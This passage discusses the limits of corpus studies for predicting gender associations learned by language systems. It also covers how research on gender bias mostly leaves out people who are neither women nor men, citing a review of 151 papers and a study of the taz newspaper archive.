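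A corpus study does not show what a program will learn from the text. It can miss links between words that appear near the same other words, and it cannot show whether a system will use "he" for a doctor whose gender nobody has stated. A newspaper could quote women and men equally often and still contain the associations that lead a system to use "he" for that doctor.

Both kinds of research mostly leave out people who are neither women nor men. Of the 151 papers on gender that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 138 considered only two genders, and 114 of those acknowledged this as a limitation. Urchs and colleagues also analyzed only two genders, because the *taz* archive contained too few references to anyone else. For groups mentioned so rarely, reading every passage by hand is probably more useful than any of the scores.
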